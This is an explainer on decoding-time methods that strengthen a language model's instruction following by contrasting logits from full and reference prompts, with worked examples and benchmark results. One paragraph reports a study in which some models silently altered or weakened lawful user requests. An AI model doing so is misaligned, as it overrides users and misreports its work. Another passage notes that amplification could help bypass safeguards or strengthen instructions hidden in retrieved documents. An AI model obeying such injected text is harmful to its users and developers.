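# Making language models follow instructions more closely at decoding time, compared with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling

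## How a model chooses its words, and why instructions get lost

Decoding-time amplification is a family of methods that make a language model follow its instructions more closely without retraining it. At each step, a language model scores the possible next words. A separate procedure, the decoding method, uses those scores to pick one word, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. An instruction plays only a small part in this choice, so amplification changes the scores before the decoding method picks a word.

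### From scores to words

The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of one. At each step the model reads everything so far, the user's request included, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(u)/τ)

Here s(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. At τ = 1 the formula leaves the logits as they are. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens, and a higher one evens them out.

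The same invented example illustrates all the methods. A user writes, "Suggest a main course. It must contain no meat." The model has written "I suggest the" so far. To keep the example simple, its vocabulary has only four tokens.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Probability if the user omits the no-meat sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| beef | 1.6 | 4.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
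| lentil | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| mushroom | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Dividing each entry in the third column by the column's sum, 16.06, gives the fourth column. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "chicken" would rise to 0.62 and that of "lentil" would fall to 0.08. At a temperature of 2, they would be 0.36 and 0.22. The tokens' ranking by probability is the same at every temperature.

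Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Here it picks "chicken" as the answer's fourth word, which breaks the instruction.

Beam search looks further ahead than greedy decoding by keeping several partial texts and ranking them by the product of their token probabilities. In practice it sums the logarithms, which gives the same ranking. With a beam of two, it keeps "chicken" and "beef" and drops the rest. If "chicken" is followed by "curry" with probability 0.40, "salad" with 0.35 and "pie" with 0.25, and "beef" by "stew" with 0.70 and "pie" with 0.30, then "beef stew" scores 0.31 × 0.70 = 0.22 and beats "chicken curry" at 0.46 × 0.40 = 0.18. This phrase is more probable than the one greedy decoding found, but it still contains meat. A beam of three gives the same result. It also keeps "lentil", but even if "soup" follows with probability 0.90, "lentil soup" scores only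 0.15 and comes fourth, behind "chicken salad" at 0.16.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, draws the next token at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. With p = 0.7, the set is "chicken" and "beef", which together hold 0.77 of the probability, so the model cannot choose a meatless dish. With p = 0.9, the set also includes "lentil" and holds 0.94, so the model chooses "lentil" with probability 0.17/0.94, or 18%, and follows the instruction only by chance.

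Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, found that greedy decoding and beam search generally suit tasks with a narrow range of right answers, such as code and translation, while sampling suits open-ended writing, where the other two fell into repetition. They mainly tested Llama 2, a model family from 2023, and the contrast was weaker in the versions tuned to behave as assistants. One reason is that tuning concentrates the probability on fewer tokens. On arithmetic problems, the average entropy of the next token, a measure of how widely the probability spreads, fell from 1.05 to 0.27. When one token is much more likely than the rest, changing the decoding method will seldom change which token is chosen, whether it is right or wrong.

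Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, give the common structure a precise form. In their account a decoder first picks a probability distribution q over the next tokens, namely the one that maximises

⟨q, s⟩ − λΩ(q)

within some permitted set. The first term is the average logit under q. The second is a penalty Ω, weighted by λ, that controls how widely q spreads. With λ = 0 all the probability falls on the top token, which is greedy decoding. With negative entropy as the penalty the solution is the softmax formula above, and λ takes the place of the temperature. Nucleus sampling narrows the permitted set to the top tokens. The instruction has no term of its own in any of these cases. It enters only through s, by way of whatever it did to the logits when the model read the prompt.

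An instruction can change the probabilities a lot without changing the word that greedy decoding picks. In the invented table, the no-meat sentence raises the probability of "lentil" from 0.05 to 0.17 and lowers that of "chicken" by 0.14, but greedy decoding still writes "chicken" because it remains the most probable word.

*IntentCoding* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which DeepSeek-Coder, an open model for writing programs, was asked for a function that decides whether a number is the sum of exactly four positive even numbers. The model correctly rejected odd inputs, but then wrote loops that start at 1 and include odd numbers, when they should start at 2 and include only even ones. With the task description masked, the token "1" had a value of 0.419 and "2" had 0.242. With the description visible, the values were 0.407 and 0.359. (The paper labels these values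 logits, but they look like probabilities.) The description narrowed the gap from 0.177 to 0.048, but greedy decoding still chose "1". One chosen example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the effect of an instruction can be measured and therefore increased.

### What happens as instructions accumulate

Most models have little trouble with a single simple requirement. Fang and colleagues built their own test, CodeConstraints, from four easy ones: the type of the numbers that a function returns, the kind of collection that holds them, the length of the collection and the range of the values. A program counts as correct only if it meets every constraint in its task. Under greedy decoding, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder succeeded on 93% of the tasks with two constraints and 23% of those with four. Another model, CodeLlama, failed when asked for a list of 41 integers,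 none smaller than n. It wrote a function that returns forty-one 1s when n is 1 and otherwise puts n in front of the result for n − 1. For every larger n, the list is too long and contains numbers that are too small.

Small, independent risks of failure would not add up to a drop that large. If the model met each constraint independently, and as reliably with four constraints as with two, a 93% success rate on two would become about 86% on four. Either each constraint became harder to meet alongside the others, or certain combinations, such as an exact length and a lower limit on the values, required a program that the model could not write.

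Chat models have shown a similar decline. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added between one and twenty if-then rules, or guardrails, to a choose-your-own-adventure game's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the assistant. Each guardrail required certain words under certain conditions. The researchers sent messages that triggered the guardrails and checked the replies with simple functions. In this "Monkey Island stress test", the pass rates of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3 approached zero as the guardrails multiplied, and so did those of o3 mini and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before they answer. The test involved no trickery, contradictory demands or long documents. Real system prompts that the researchers collected from two public platforms contained 5.1 guardrails on average.

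Those models date from early 2025 or earlier. For 2026 models, the answer depends heavily on what the instructions require and how one counts.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types that a program can check, such as a number of paragraphs, a banned letter or a maximum word length. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 reached that point at six, and 12 of the 15 models reached it at three or fewer. The success rate on individual constraints fell much more slowly, starting at 72% and shrinking by a factor of 0.922 for each constraint added. With eight constraints, the models met each one 41% of the time on average, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. If a model meets each constraint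 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet all of a set of seven only 48% of the time.

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread the constraints over a conversation of four to ten turns and scored only the last reply. Averaged across 14 models, 33.4% of replies met the constraint when there was only one. When there were two, 20.5% met both, and when there were three, 12.5% met them all. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks overall. The benchmark included only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries, so impossible demands do not explain the failures, but the demands were exacting, such as putting a keyword at a set position in the text. On looser requirements, such as a persona or a scope, the same models met 90.6% of the individual items. Models also do worse when constraints branch into further constraints. In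 *IFHierBench* (2026), the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell from 74.7% to 6.0% as this tree of constraints deepened.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) had models draft documents under as many as 80 constraints, most of them tied to one section of the outline. Adding constraints elsewhere in the document barely hurt a given section for the leading models, with its score falling by 0.4% to 1.5% per step, compared with 5.5% for the small GPT-5 nano. Models struggled more with constraints that governed the whole text. None scored above 0.85 on those, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.66 and 0.65.

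The number of instructions matters least when each one is only a word to include. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced a test that asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* repeated the test in May 2026, and several new models made no mistakes at 500. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, except for one dip at 4,000. Arize sells monitoring software for AI systems and ran the test itself, with few repetitions, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance.

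GPT-5.5 took part in several of these studies, and its results in three of them show how wide the spread is.

| Test | What GPT-5.5 had to satisfy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arize | Up to 5,000 required words | 99% of the words present |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Constraints tied to single sections | Average score 0.96 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Constraints on the whole document | Average score 0.71 |
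| Vasileva | Seven mixed constraints, all to hold at once | Fewer than half of the replies satisfied all seven |

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Arize and Goldstein and colleagues give credit for each instruction kept, whereas Vasileva gives none unless all are kept. The rest comes from the kind of instruction. A model has to include a required word only once, but it must follow a sentence count or a rule about the length of every word until the end. Vasileva found that each added constraint removed twice as large a share of the initial success rate for structural constraints like these as for constraints on wording. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on which instructions they are and whether all of them have to hold. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, and its successors may well do better.

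Measured compliance also depends on who checks the answers. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) recounts an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a language model serving as judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while a checking program passed only 21.3%. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that a judge model that flags a violation when it checks one rule alone may miss the same violation when it checks a larger set that includes the rule. This probably contributes to the gap. Compliance figures from judge models therefore deserve the most suspicion when there are many instructions.

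Researchers disagree about why the joint success rate collapses. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tested three commercial models, attributes it to interference between instructions. Vasileva tested for interference directly by checking whether failing one constraint made failing another more likely, and found an average correlation of only 0.067 across 601 pairs. The order of the constraints hardly mattered either. Kutomanov's experiment also suggests that interference isn't the main cause. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, had to replace words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules, each concerning a different word, so that no rule could conflict with another. Its success still declined as the list grew, and it could follow about 37 or 38 rules at 95% accuracy. It seems that adding instructions makes a model slightly less likely to follow each one, even when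 they don't conflict, and these small losses multiply. On Vasileva's account, only a higher success rate on individual constraints will help much, and amplification attempts to raise that rate.

Models break some instructions for reasons unrelated to load. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests and counted how often a model altered or weakened the request without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models combined. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude cases, the replies in about three quarters of them conceded that the model had substituted its own judgment for the user's. Such a model has processed the instruction but departed from it anyway. A weak effect on the logits doesn't describe this failure well, and strengthening that effect may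 not fix it.

### Attention dilution and forgetting

Instructions may also get lost as the answer moves further from the prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which at each step compute attention weights that determine how much every earlier token contributes to the next one. Within each attention unit, the weights add up to one. A 100-token prompt gets all the attention when the answer begins. After 900 tokens of answer, the prompt makes up a tenth of the text and would get a tenth of the attention if the weights were even.

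In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2025) measured the share of last-layer attention that five code-writing models gave to the user's prompt, and found that it shrank as the program grew. They call this attention dilution and suggest that it is an important cause of errors, because the model's attention shifts from the request to its own recent output. As evidence, they compared the lengths of passed and failed programs on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Failed programs were longer on average, at 418 versus 294 on easy problems, 664 versus 475 on medium ones and 784 versus 400 on hard ones.

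Grouping by difficulty partly answers the most obvious objection, that hard problems need longer programs and are also more likely to make the model fail. But the three grades are coarse, and the harder problems within a grade may still have longer solutions. Errors may also make programs longer, since a model that makes an early mistake may go on to patch special cases or repeat itself. Separating these possibilities requires holding the task fixed and changing only the distance between the instruction and the place where it applies.

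A few experiments come close to that, with mixed results. Kutomanov describes a dialogue test in which the share of requirements that were followed fell from 0.81 at the first turn to 0.64 at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average. Only their position and number of mentions had changed, which suggests that distance matters, although a second mention may also work as emphasis. But Xu and colleagues found that, in conversations of up to ten turns, constraints from the opening turn were followed as often as those from the last one. In another study that Kutomanov reports, even a single constraint lost more than 11% over 50 turns. Forgetting over long stretches looks real, but it cannot be the main reason for the collapse on CodeConstraints, where answers were limited to 256 tokens and DeepSeek-Coder still fell from 93%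 to 23%.

The most detailed theory of how a prompt's influence fades is in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, October 2026). To measure how much of a prompt is left inside the model after t further tokens, Xiang put the same human-written continuation after two different prompts and compared the model's internal states along it. With the same continuation, any difference had to come from the prompts and not from the different texts the model would have written after them. The difference shrank approximately as t^(−α). In trained models, beyond the first layers, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7, so when the text is ten times as long, about 20% to 28% of the difference remains. In untrained copies of the same networks, the difference shrank more slowly, with α between 0.2 and 0.5, so training appears to speed up forgetting.

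Xiang also proves an upper bound, starting from the dilution described above. When i later tokens follow a prompt of P tokens, and the attention scores stay within fixed limits, the prompt's share of the attention is at most a constant times P/(P + i). The prompt also has an indirect effect, which Xiang calls relay. The internal states of later tokens depend partly on the prompt, so some of its influence reaches the model when it attends to them. Each additional layer allows another round of relay, which contributes at most one logarithmic factor. For a model with L layers, the difference between the two internal states is therefore at most of the order of P(log t)^(L−1)/t, provided also that the activations entering the model's normalisation steps do not come too close to zero. As t grows, the prompt's influence on the next token, given the text already written, approaches zero.

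The words "given the text already written" are important. A prompt in French may leave no trace in the model's internal state, yet the answer can stay in French because the French text so far makes more French likely. An instruction to end with a price has no such support, since nothing in the text reflects it until the end. Xiang's theorem does not rank instructions by how much the text supports them, but the ranking seems a natural reading of it.

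The theorem's bound is not informative at practical lengths. It becomes informative only when t is much larger than P times a factor that grows exponentially with the spread of the attention scores. In a trained model of 160 million parameters, that factor exceeded ten million even in the early layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens would require more than a billion tokens. The measured exponents do not follow from the proof. They also come from small models, none above about 1.5 billion parameters, and would need to be checked before being applied to a frontier system.

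Two of Xiang's further results bear on Tian and Zhang's dilution hypothesis. First, attention weights are a misleading measure of how much information flows from the prompt, because trained models put a lot of weight on certain tokens, often the very first, that contribute little content. A falling share of attention is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it appears. Second, Xiang added a bonus to the prompt's attention scores. A mild bonus that grew with the length of the text improved adherence to instructions, but it slightly raised perplexity (the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better), and the model began to echo the instruction in its answers. In conversations of several turns, a constant bonus of the same average size worked just as well, so the gain came from giving the instruction more weight and did not depend on matching the rate of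 forgetting. Such a bonus may help even when an instruction fails for reasons other than distance.

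## Isolating what the instruction contributes

Xiang's bonus changed the attention scores inside the model. Amplification changes only the logits that come out, so it first has to establish how much the instruction contributes to each of them. The model reads the same partial answer twice, once after the full prompt and once after a reference prompt that lacks the instruction or contains a changed version of it. Subtracting the second set of logits from the first gives the instruction signal:

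Δ(v) = s_full(v) − s_ref(v)

In the invented main-course example, the simplest reference prompt is the request without the no-meat sentence. The table uses log probabilities instead of logits. The two differ only by a constant that is the same for every token, which does not affect the softmax.

| Next token | Log probability with the no-meat sentence | Log probability without it | Instruction signal | Probability after adding the signal once |
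|---|---|---|---|---|
| chicken | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| beef | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.20 |
| lentil | −1.8 | −3.0 | +1.2 | 0.41 |
| mushroom | −2.8 | −3.9 | +1.1 | 0.14 |

"Lentil" is now the most probable token, so greedy decoding follows the user's instruction. The real example from Fang and colleagues, where the loops should have started at 2, would need a smaller adjustment. Adding 0.3 to 0.4 times the signal would raise "2" above "1", with the exact amount depending on whether the published values are probabilities or logits.

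Bayes' theorem shows what the subtraction measures. If the reference prompt simply lacks the instruction, and the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, then

Δ(v) = log P(instruction | text so far, v) − log P(instruction | text so far)

The signal measures how much evidence token v adds that the prompt contained this instruction. If the instruction asks for a meatless dish, "lentil" is good evidence that it was present, while "chicken" is weak evidence that it was absent. If the reference prompt contains a different instruction, the signal measures how much v supports the first instruction over the second. Anything the two prompts share cancels out, and most of the practical advice on reference prompts follows from that.

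Amplifying an instruction's effect therefore does nothing if the instruction does not change the logits. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), a study of questions about images, reports such a case. On one set of food photographs, Gemma-3 did not respond to an instruction about abstaining from answering, and a decoding method built to preserve the instruction's effect could not make it abstain.

### What to put in the instruction's place

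| Reference prompt | What the model reads in the reference run |
|---|---|
| Masked | "Suggest a main course." and then filler as long as the no-meat sentence |
| Deleted | "Suggest a main course." |
| Random words | "Suggest a main course. Umbrella." |
| Opposite | "Suggest a main course. Always do the opposite of what you are asked." |
| Explicit negative | "Suggest a main course. It must contain meat." |
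| Default system prompt | The user's whole request, with a standard system prompt in place of the developer's own |

Masking keeps every other word in its original position. Position matters to a transformer, so with a shorter reference prompt, some of the difference could come from words having moved. Tian and Zhang's method, Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA), replaces the chosen words with a special token, using the unknown-word token in Code Llama and the padding token in DeepSeek-Coder. Fang and colleagues instead stop the model from attending to the words. Tian and Zhang treat the filler tokens as almost meaningless, but models rarely encounter a row of them in the middle of a prompt, and any effect of this unusual input becomes part of the signal.

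Deleting the instruction gives a comparison with what the model would have written without it. *DIAL* (2026) contrasts a request such as "How do vaccines work?" with the same request plus "Keep it short", and uses the amplified probabilities to train a small add-on for the model. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes the same contrast for background documents, where it is called context-aware decoding. In both cases, an ordinary prompt remains after the deletion. Deletion is more doubtful when it leaves an empty prompt. *Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that image generators are trained with empty prompts and language models are not, so a language model's logits after an empty prompt are poorly calibrated. This objection has little force when the remaining text is a request the model could have received in normal use. Deletion also shifts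 the positions of later tokens, but the effect is limited because most current models encode only the distance between tokens, and only the distances across the gap change.

Instructions in a system prompt often conflict with habits from training. In an example from *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model told to play a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees. The paper uses a default system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", as its reference. The assistant's habits are strongest in the run with that prompt, so subtracting it pushes the answer away from them. The paper also tests a negative prompt, which describes the behaviour to avoid. For assistants that should turn away questions outside their field, this prompt described an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. With it, the models largely continued to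 answer legitimate questions, which they had refused more often with the default reference. This is probably because a default reference amplifies every effect of the custom prompt, including general caution, while a negative prompt targets one fault.

Some methods keep the instruction in the reference prompt and add other text. Yang and colleagues append the words "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text so far, which lets them reuse the stored computations of the first run. Instruction Contrastive Decoding, as *CONCOR* (2026) describes it, puts a disturbing prefix or role description before the original instruction to reduce false statements about images. Since the instruction is in both prompts, these contrasts isolate the effect of the added words. The methods may still be useful, and Yang and colleagues report better results on reasoning and coding problems, but such gains are not evidence that a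 method strengthens instructions.

The cancellation can even do harm. In *Lost in Contrast*, both runs contained the instruction about abstaining, and only the image differed. Where the instruction had a stronger effect in the run with the altered or missing image, subtracting that run made abstention less likely. Adding a third run solved this by allowing the image's effect to be scaled without changing the instruction's.

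### Instructive Decoding

Random words and the "opposite" instruction come from an early method, Instructive Decoding. It grew out of contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits of a weak "amateur" model from those of a stronger "expert". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, did without the amateur and gave the same model a bad prompt. At each step their method picks the token with the highest value of

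z − εz̃

where z stands for the logits under the real instruction, z̃ for those under a "noisy" one, and ε is normally 0.3. This is amplification in another notation, since z − 0.3z̃ equals 0.7 × [z + 0.43(z − z̃)].

Four noisy instructions were tested. The first was the original instruction with some words cut and the rest shuffled, the second was no instruction ("null"), and the third was a single random word. The fourth, "opposite", included the sentence "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked."

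The main test used 119 English tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection, with 100 examples each. The models' instruction training used other tasks from the same collection. The Tk-Instruct models tested have 0.77 billion (Large), 3 billion (XL) and 11 billion (XXL) parameters, and OpenSNI is a version of LLaMA with 7 billion. The score is Rouge-L, which measures, out of 100, how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order.

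| Model | Ordinary greedy decoding | Cut and shuffled | Null | Random word | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Large | 41.10 | 41.68 | 41.79 | 41.77 | 42.21 |
| Tk-XL | 45.36 | 46.37 | 46.35 | 46.46 | 46.69 |
| Tk-XXL | 46.01 | 46.98 | 47.29 | 47.26 | 47.43 |
| OpenSNI | 48.05 | 48.46 | 49.04 | 49.00 | 49.47 |

"Opposite" did best with every model and raised Tk-XL above the ordinary score of the much larger Tk-XXL. But most of the gain came from having any reference without the instruction, since the null prompt alone produced 62% to 90% of the gain from "opposite". The gains are small, at 1.1 to 1.4 points, and the paper gives two values for the OpenSNI baseline that differ by 0.2. On a second collection, with instructions written by a language model, Tk-Large rose from 43.25 to 44.57 with the null prompt but only to 43.42 with "opposite".

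Two models that were not trained on Super-NaturalInstructions gained more. With "opposite", T0 (3 billion parameters) rose from 26.58 to 29.46, and Alpaca (7 billion) rose from 23.61 to 31.38. Their low baselines left more room for improvement.

Kim and colleagues also used the noisy instructions on their own, in place of the real one and without any subtraction. Scores fell, and they report a strong positive correlation between how far a noisy instruction lowered the score and how much subtracting its logits helped. "Opposite" ranked highest on both. This makes sense, because a prompt that leads to bad answers also leads to high logits for the tokens one wants to avoid. The correlation is weak evidence for a general rule, however, because it depends largely on "opposite". There were only four noisy instructions, and for any given model, three of them gave overall scores within 0.6 points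 of one another. Using 100 random words instead of one as the noisy instruction slightly lowered Tk-XL's score, from 46.46 to 46.11.

Other results fit the principle that whatever the prompts share cancels out. When the reference contained both the "opposite" text and the original instruction, there was no improvement. In another test, the full prompt included two worked examples of the task, which show the model what to do even without an instruction. Repeating the examples in the reference lowered the score in all six comparisons. With the null prompt, Tk-Large scored 47.94 when the reference left the examples out and 46.95 when it included them, which is below the 47.63 of ordinary decoding. A reference prompt should therefore contain no hint of the behaviour one wants to amplify.

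The two runs always share the partial answer, which reveals more of the instruction as it grows. Kim and colleagues counted how often the real and the "opposite" instruction led OpenSNI to different top tokens. This happened at 60% of positions in classification tasks, where answers are short, and at 23% in tasks that call for longer text. They attribute the lower rate to the influence of the text already written. The decoding rule changed only about 7% of the tokens in either group, mostly ones the model had been unsure about.

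Scores fell on some types of task, though not the same ones for every model. OpenSNI with "opposite" lost 8.8 points on word analogies and 9.3 on coreference resolution (working out what a word refers to), on which all three Tk-Instruct models improved. Tk-XL lost 3.0 points on keyword tagging and 2.5 on rewriting questions. The Tk-Instruct models also tended to do worse at finding a phrase that several sentences share.

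Kim and colleagues found that many wrong answers contained words from the instruction where the task required words from the input. One instruction asked the model to fill a blank with one of two objects mentioned in a question, "for example 'trophy' and 'suitcase'". The question was about a patient whose doctor recommended more carbohydrates and more exercise. The right answer was "exercise", but ordinary decoding gave "diet" and Instructive Decoding gave "trophy". The instruction had made "trophy" more likely merely by mentioning it, and the subtraction does not separate this effect from the intended one. Xiang's attention bonus led to similar repetition of words from the instruction. If the reference prompt kept the example and left out only the rule, the effect of the mention should cancel out. Some of the lost points may also be an artefact of the scoring, since an answer can score points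 on Rouge-L merely by copying part of the input.

With random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, Instructive Decoding with the null prompt as reference lowered Tk-XL's score from 43.17 to 41.61. Kim and colleagues explain that the subtraction evens out the probabilities, so poor tokens are sampled more often. In the rewritten rule, all logits are multiplied by 1 − ε, which is 0.7 at the usual ε. This has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, so the experiment compared two temperatures as well as two methods. Dividing the result by 1 − ε before sampling would remove the temperature difference. Greedy decoding is unaffected because changing the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely.

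### Does the mathematics justify adding the signal?

Tian and Zhang support SPA with a derivation. Let F(ω) be the model's logits when the influence of the chosen words is scaled by ω. Then F(1) is the ordinary output, F(0) is the output with the words masked, and the aim is to find F for some ω above 1. A first-order Taylor expansion around 0 gives

F(ω) ≈ F(0) + ω·F′(0)

The slope F′(0) is unknown. They estimate it from the two points they can compute, on the assumption that the interval from 0 to 1 is sufficiently small:

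F′(0) ≈ F(1) − F(0)

Putting the second line into the first yields

F(ω) ≈ ω·F(1) + (1 − ω)·F(0)

which is the amplification rule, with ω = 1 + α.

The interval is large, spanning the whole effect of the instruction from absent to fully present, so the estimate is good only if the curve is nearly straight over that range. Tian and Zhang themselves note that language models are non-linear. Suppose that the instruction raises a certain logit by 2(1 − e^(−3ω)), which soon levels off as ω increases. The true slope at ω = 0 is 6, but the estimate is 1.9. At ω = 2, the formula gives an increase of 3.8, when the true increase is just under 2.

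The rule is more reliable than this argument for it suggests, because it uses the straight line through F(0) and F(1) and is therefore exact at ω = 1, whatever the slope at 0. If F is smooth, the error in each logit at other values of ω is ½·ω(ω − 1)·F″(ξ), where ξ is some point in the range that covers 0, 1 and ω. The factor multiplying F″ is 0.16 at ω = 1.25, 0.38 at 1.5 and 1 at 2, so a small step beyond 1 adds little error unless F curves sharply.

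A more basic difficulty is that F has a clear meaning only at 0 and 1. Tian and Zhang explain that multiplying a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, is not the same as scaling the word's influence, because the embedding also carries other information, such as position. But they name no other input that would produce F(1.5), so there is no true value to check the approximation against.

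In an appendix, Tian and Zhang consider adding the second-order term, which requires F″(0) ≈ F(1) − 2F(0) + F(−1). They obtain F(−1) from the linear formula as 2F(0) − F(1), which makes the whole expression zero. The second-order version is therefore identical to the linear one, and their agreement is not evidence of how much the curve bends. Detecting a bend would take a third measured point. Tian and Zhang then turn to experiments, in which performance rises to a single peak and then declines as ω grows, so tuning can find a good value. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not make the method "mathematically proven", as they call it in their conclusion. Bayes' theorem gives a better reason to add the signal, though it doesn't determine how much of it to add.

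### Which words to mask

SPA lets the user select which words in the prompt to emphasize. In the prompt "Given a string, count the number of uppercase vowels", one might select only "uppercase vowels", hoping that the program will not count lowercase ones. Tian and Zhang tested whether such narrow selections work better on HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks, using six code-writing models and tuning the strength separately for each selection. Selecting the whole natural-language description raised the share of solved tasks by 5.48 points on average. Adding the test cases to the selection reduced the gain to 5.11 points, adding the source code instead reduced it to 4.87, and adding both reduced it to 4.76. Selecting just the key words that human programmers had marked as important raised the share by only 3.66 points.

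The differences among the broad selections are slight. Six models and 164 tasks make 984 attempts, so the gap between 5.48 and 4.76 is about seven solved tasks. Selecting the key words solved about 18 fewer tasks than selecting the description. It also came last on the other three benchmarks that had such marks, although one of these reuses the HumanEval tasks with more test cases, and another reuses the third's tasks in the same way.

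Tian and Zhang suggest that constant emphasis on a few key words may interfere with generation at steps where other words matter. They also suggest that separators and other tokens without much meaning, which the key words leave out, may help the model write correctly. A third possibility is that the model can often predict the missing words from the rest of the sentence, which would make the signal weak. Whatever the cause, a complete description is the safer choice when the whole task needs emphasis.

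The mask also has to cover every place where the instruction appears. Fang and colleagues locate the words with a text-pattern search, and what they mask varies by benchmark. For HumanEval, they mask the description and its examples. For IFEvalCode, which adds style rules to programming tasks, they mask only the list of rules, so the task itself gets no emphasis. For LiveCodeBench, they mask the problem statement. In the sample they print, the task is to find the second-largest element of a sequence, but an unmasked explanation further down still identifies which element is the second largest. The model can work out much of the task from that explanation in the reference run, which probably weakens the signal.

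Masking only one constraint amplifies that constraint alone. For the list of 41 integers that CodeLlama failed to produce correctly, the length signal is the difference between the logits with all four constraints present and the logits with only the length masked. Fang and colleagues tested this on their CodeConstraints tasks, masking either the length or the range of values. All three models followed the chosen constraint more often than under greedy decoding.

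This suits a case where a checking program has found one broken rule. Tian and Zhang propose a similar loop, in which the model identifies the requirements it missed and SPA then emphasises them. The other constraints need checking again afterwards, because a token that helps with the length may be wrong for the values. The separate signals also don't always add up to the signal for the whole instruction. If two constraints imply each other, masking only one changes almost nothing, so each signal is close to zero even though the two constraints together have a large effect.

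### Whose instructions get amplified

The choice of which words to mask also determines whose request gets more weight, even though the formula stays the same. For example, if a restaurant's system prompt tells the assistant to recommend grilled meat first and a guest asks for a dish without meat, masking the guest's sentence makes "lentil" more likely, while masking the system prompt makes "beef" more likely.

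SPA and the method of Fang and colleagues amplify the user's request, while Dong and colleagues amplify the system prompt. Their two runs contain the same user message, so its effect largely cancels. IFEval, a benchmark of checkable demands such as length limits, puts everything in the user's message, so they had GPT-4o move each prompt's constraints to the system prompt and leave the question in the user's message. This move alone changed strict accuracy by about 0.3 points at most in any of their five models, so it does not explain the improvement they found with amplification.

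Developers need to be careful about which text they amplify when a user's message may conflict with their rules. Amplifying the message gives it more weight against those rules, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people get around safeguards. A mask that includes a pasted e-mail or a retrieved document would also amplify any instructions hidden there.

### Contrasting layers instead of prompts

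A related technique needs no reference prompt. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, and one can compute provisional logits from a layer partway up. The method DoLa, originally designed to make answers more factual, compares these with the final logits. Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, adapted it to FLAN-T5, an older family of instruction-trained models. At each step they find the earlier layer M whose probabilities differ most from those of the final layer N, and use

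s_N + λ(s_N − s_M)

This has the same form as amplification, but the difference measures what the later layers add, whether or not it relates to the instruction. On IFEval, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 22.9% in the smallest of four models, hardly changed in the second largest, and fell in the other two, from 26.4% to 23.0% and from 28.8% to 25.3%.

The results depended on the kind of instruction. In one task the text had to contain the word "lacking". Where the word would have fitted, it ranked 3,992nd in the twelfth layer and fifth in the last, and the contrast raised it to first. Another task was to write a blog post ending with "Naomi thanks you for reading." Ordinary decoding produced only that sentence. With the contrast, the model wrote a more natural post but left out the required ending. Sun and colleagues explain that the ending was already present in both layers, so the subtraction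 did not strengthen it but did strengthen the fluent prose that only the later layers had added. They attribute part of the problem to FLAN-T5's design, in which every decoder layer attends to the prompt again and the intermediate predictions are unstable. Models with another design might do better, but the difference between layers would still not isolate the instruction's effect.

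## Choosing how strongly to amplify

The last step of amplification is to multiply the instruction signal by a strength, α, and add it to the ordinary logits:

adjusted logits = z + α(z − z̃)

As in Instructive Decoding, z stands for the logits under the full prompt and z̃ for those under the reference prompt. The formula returns z at α = 0 and z̃ at α = −1, and values in between weaken the instruction's effect.

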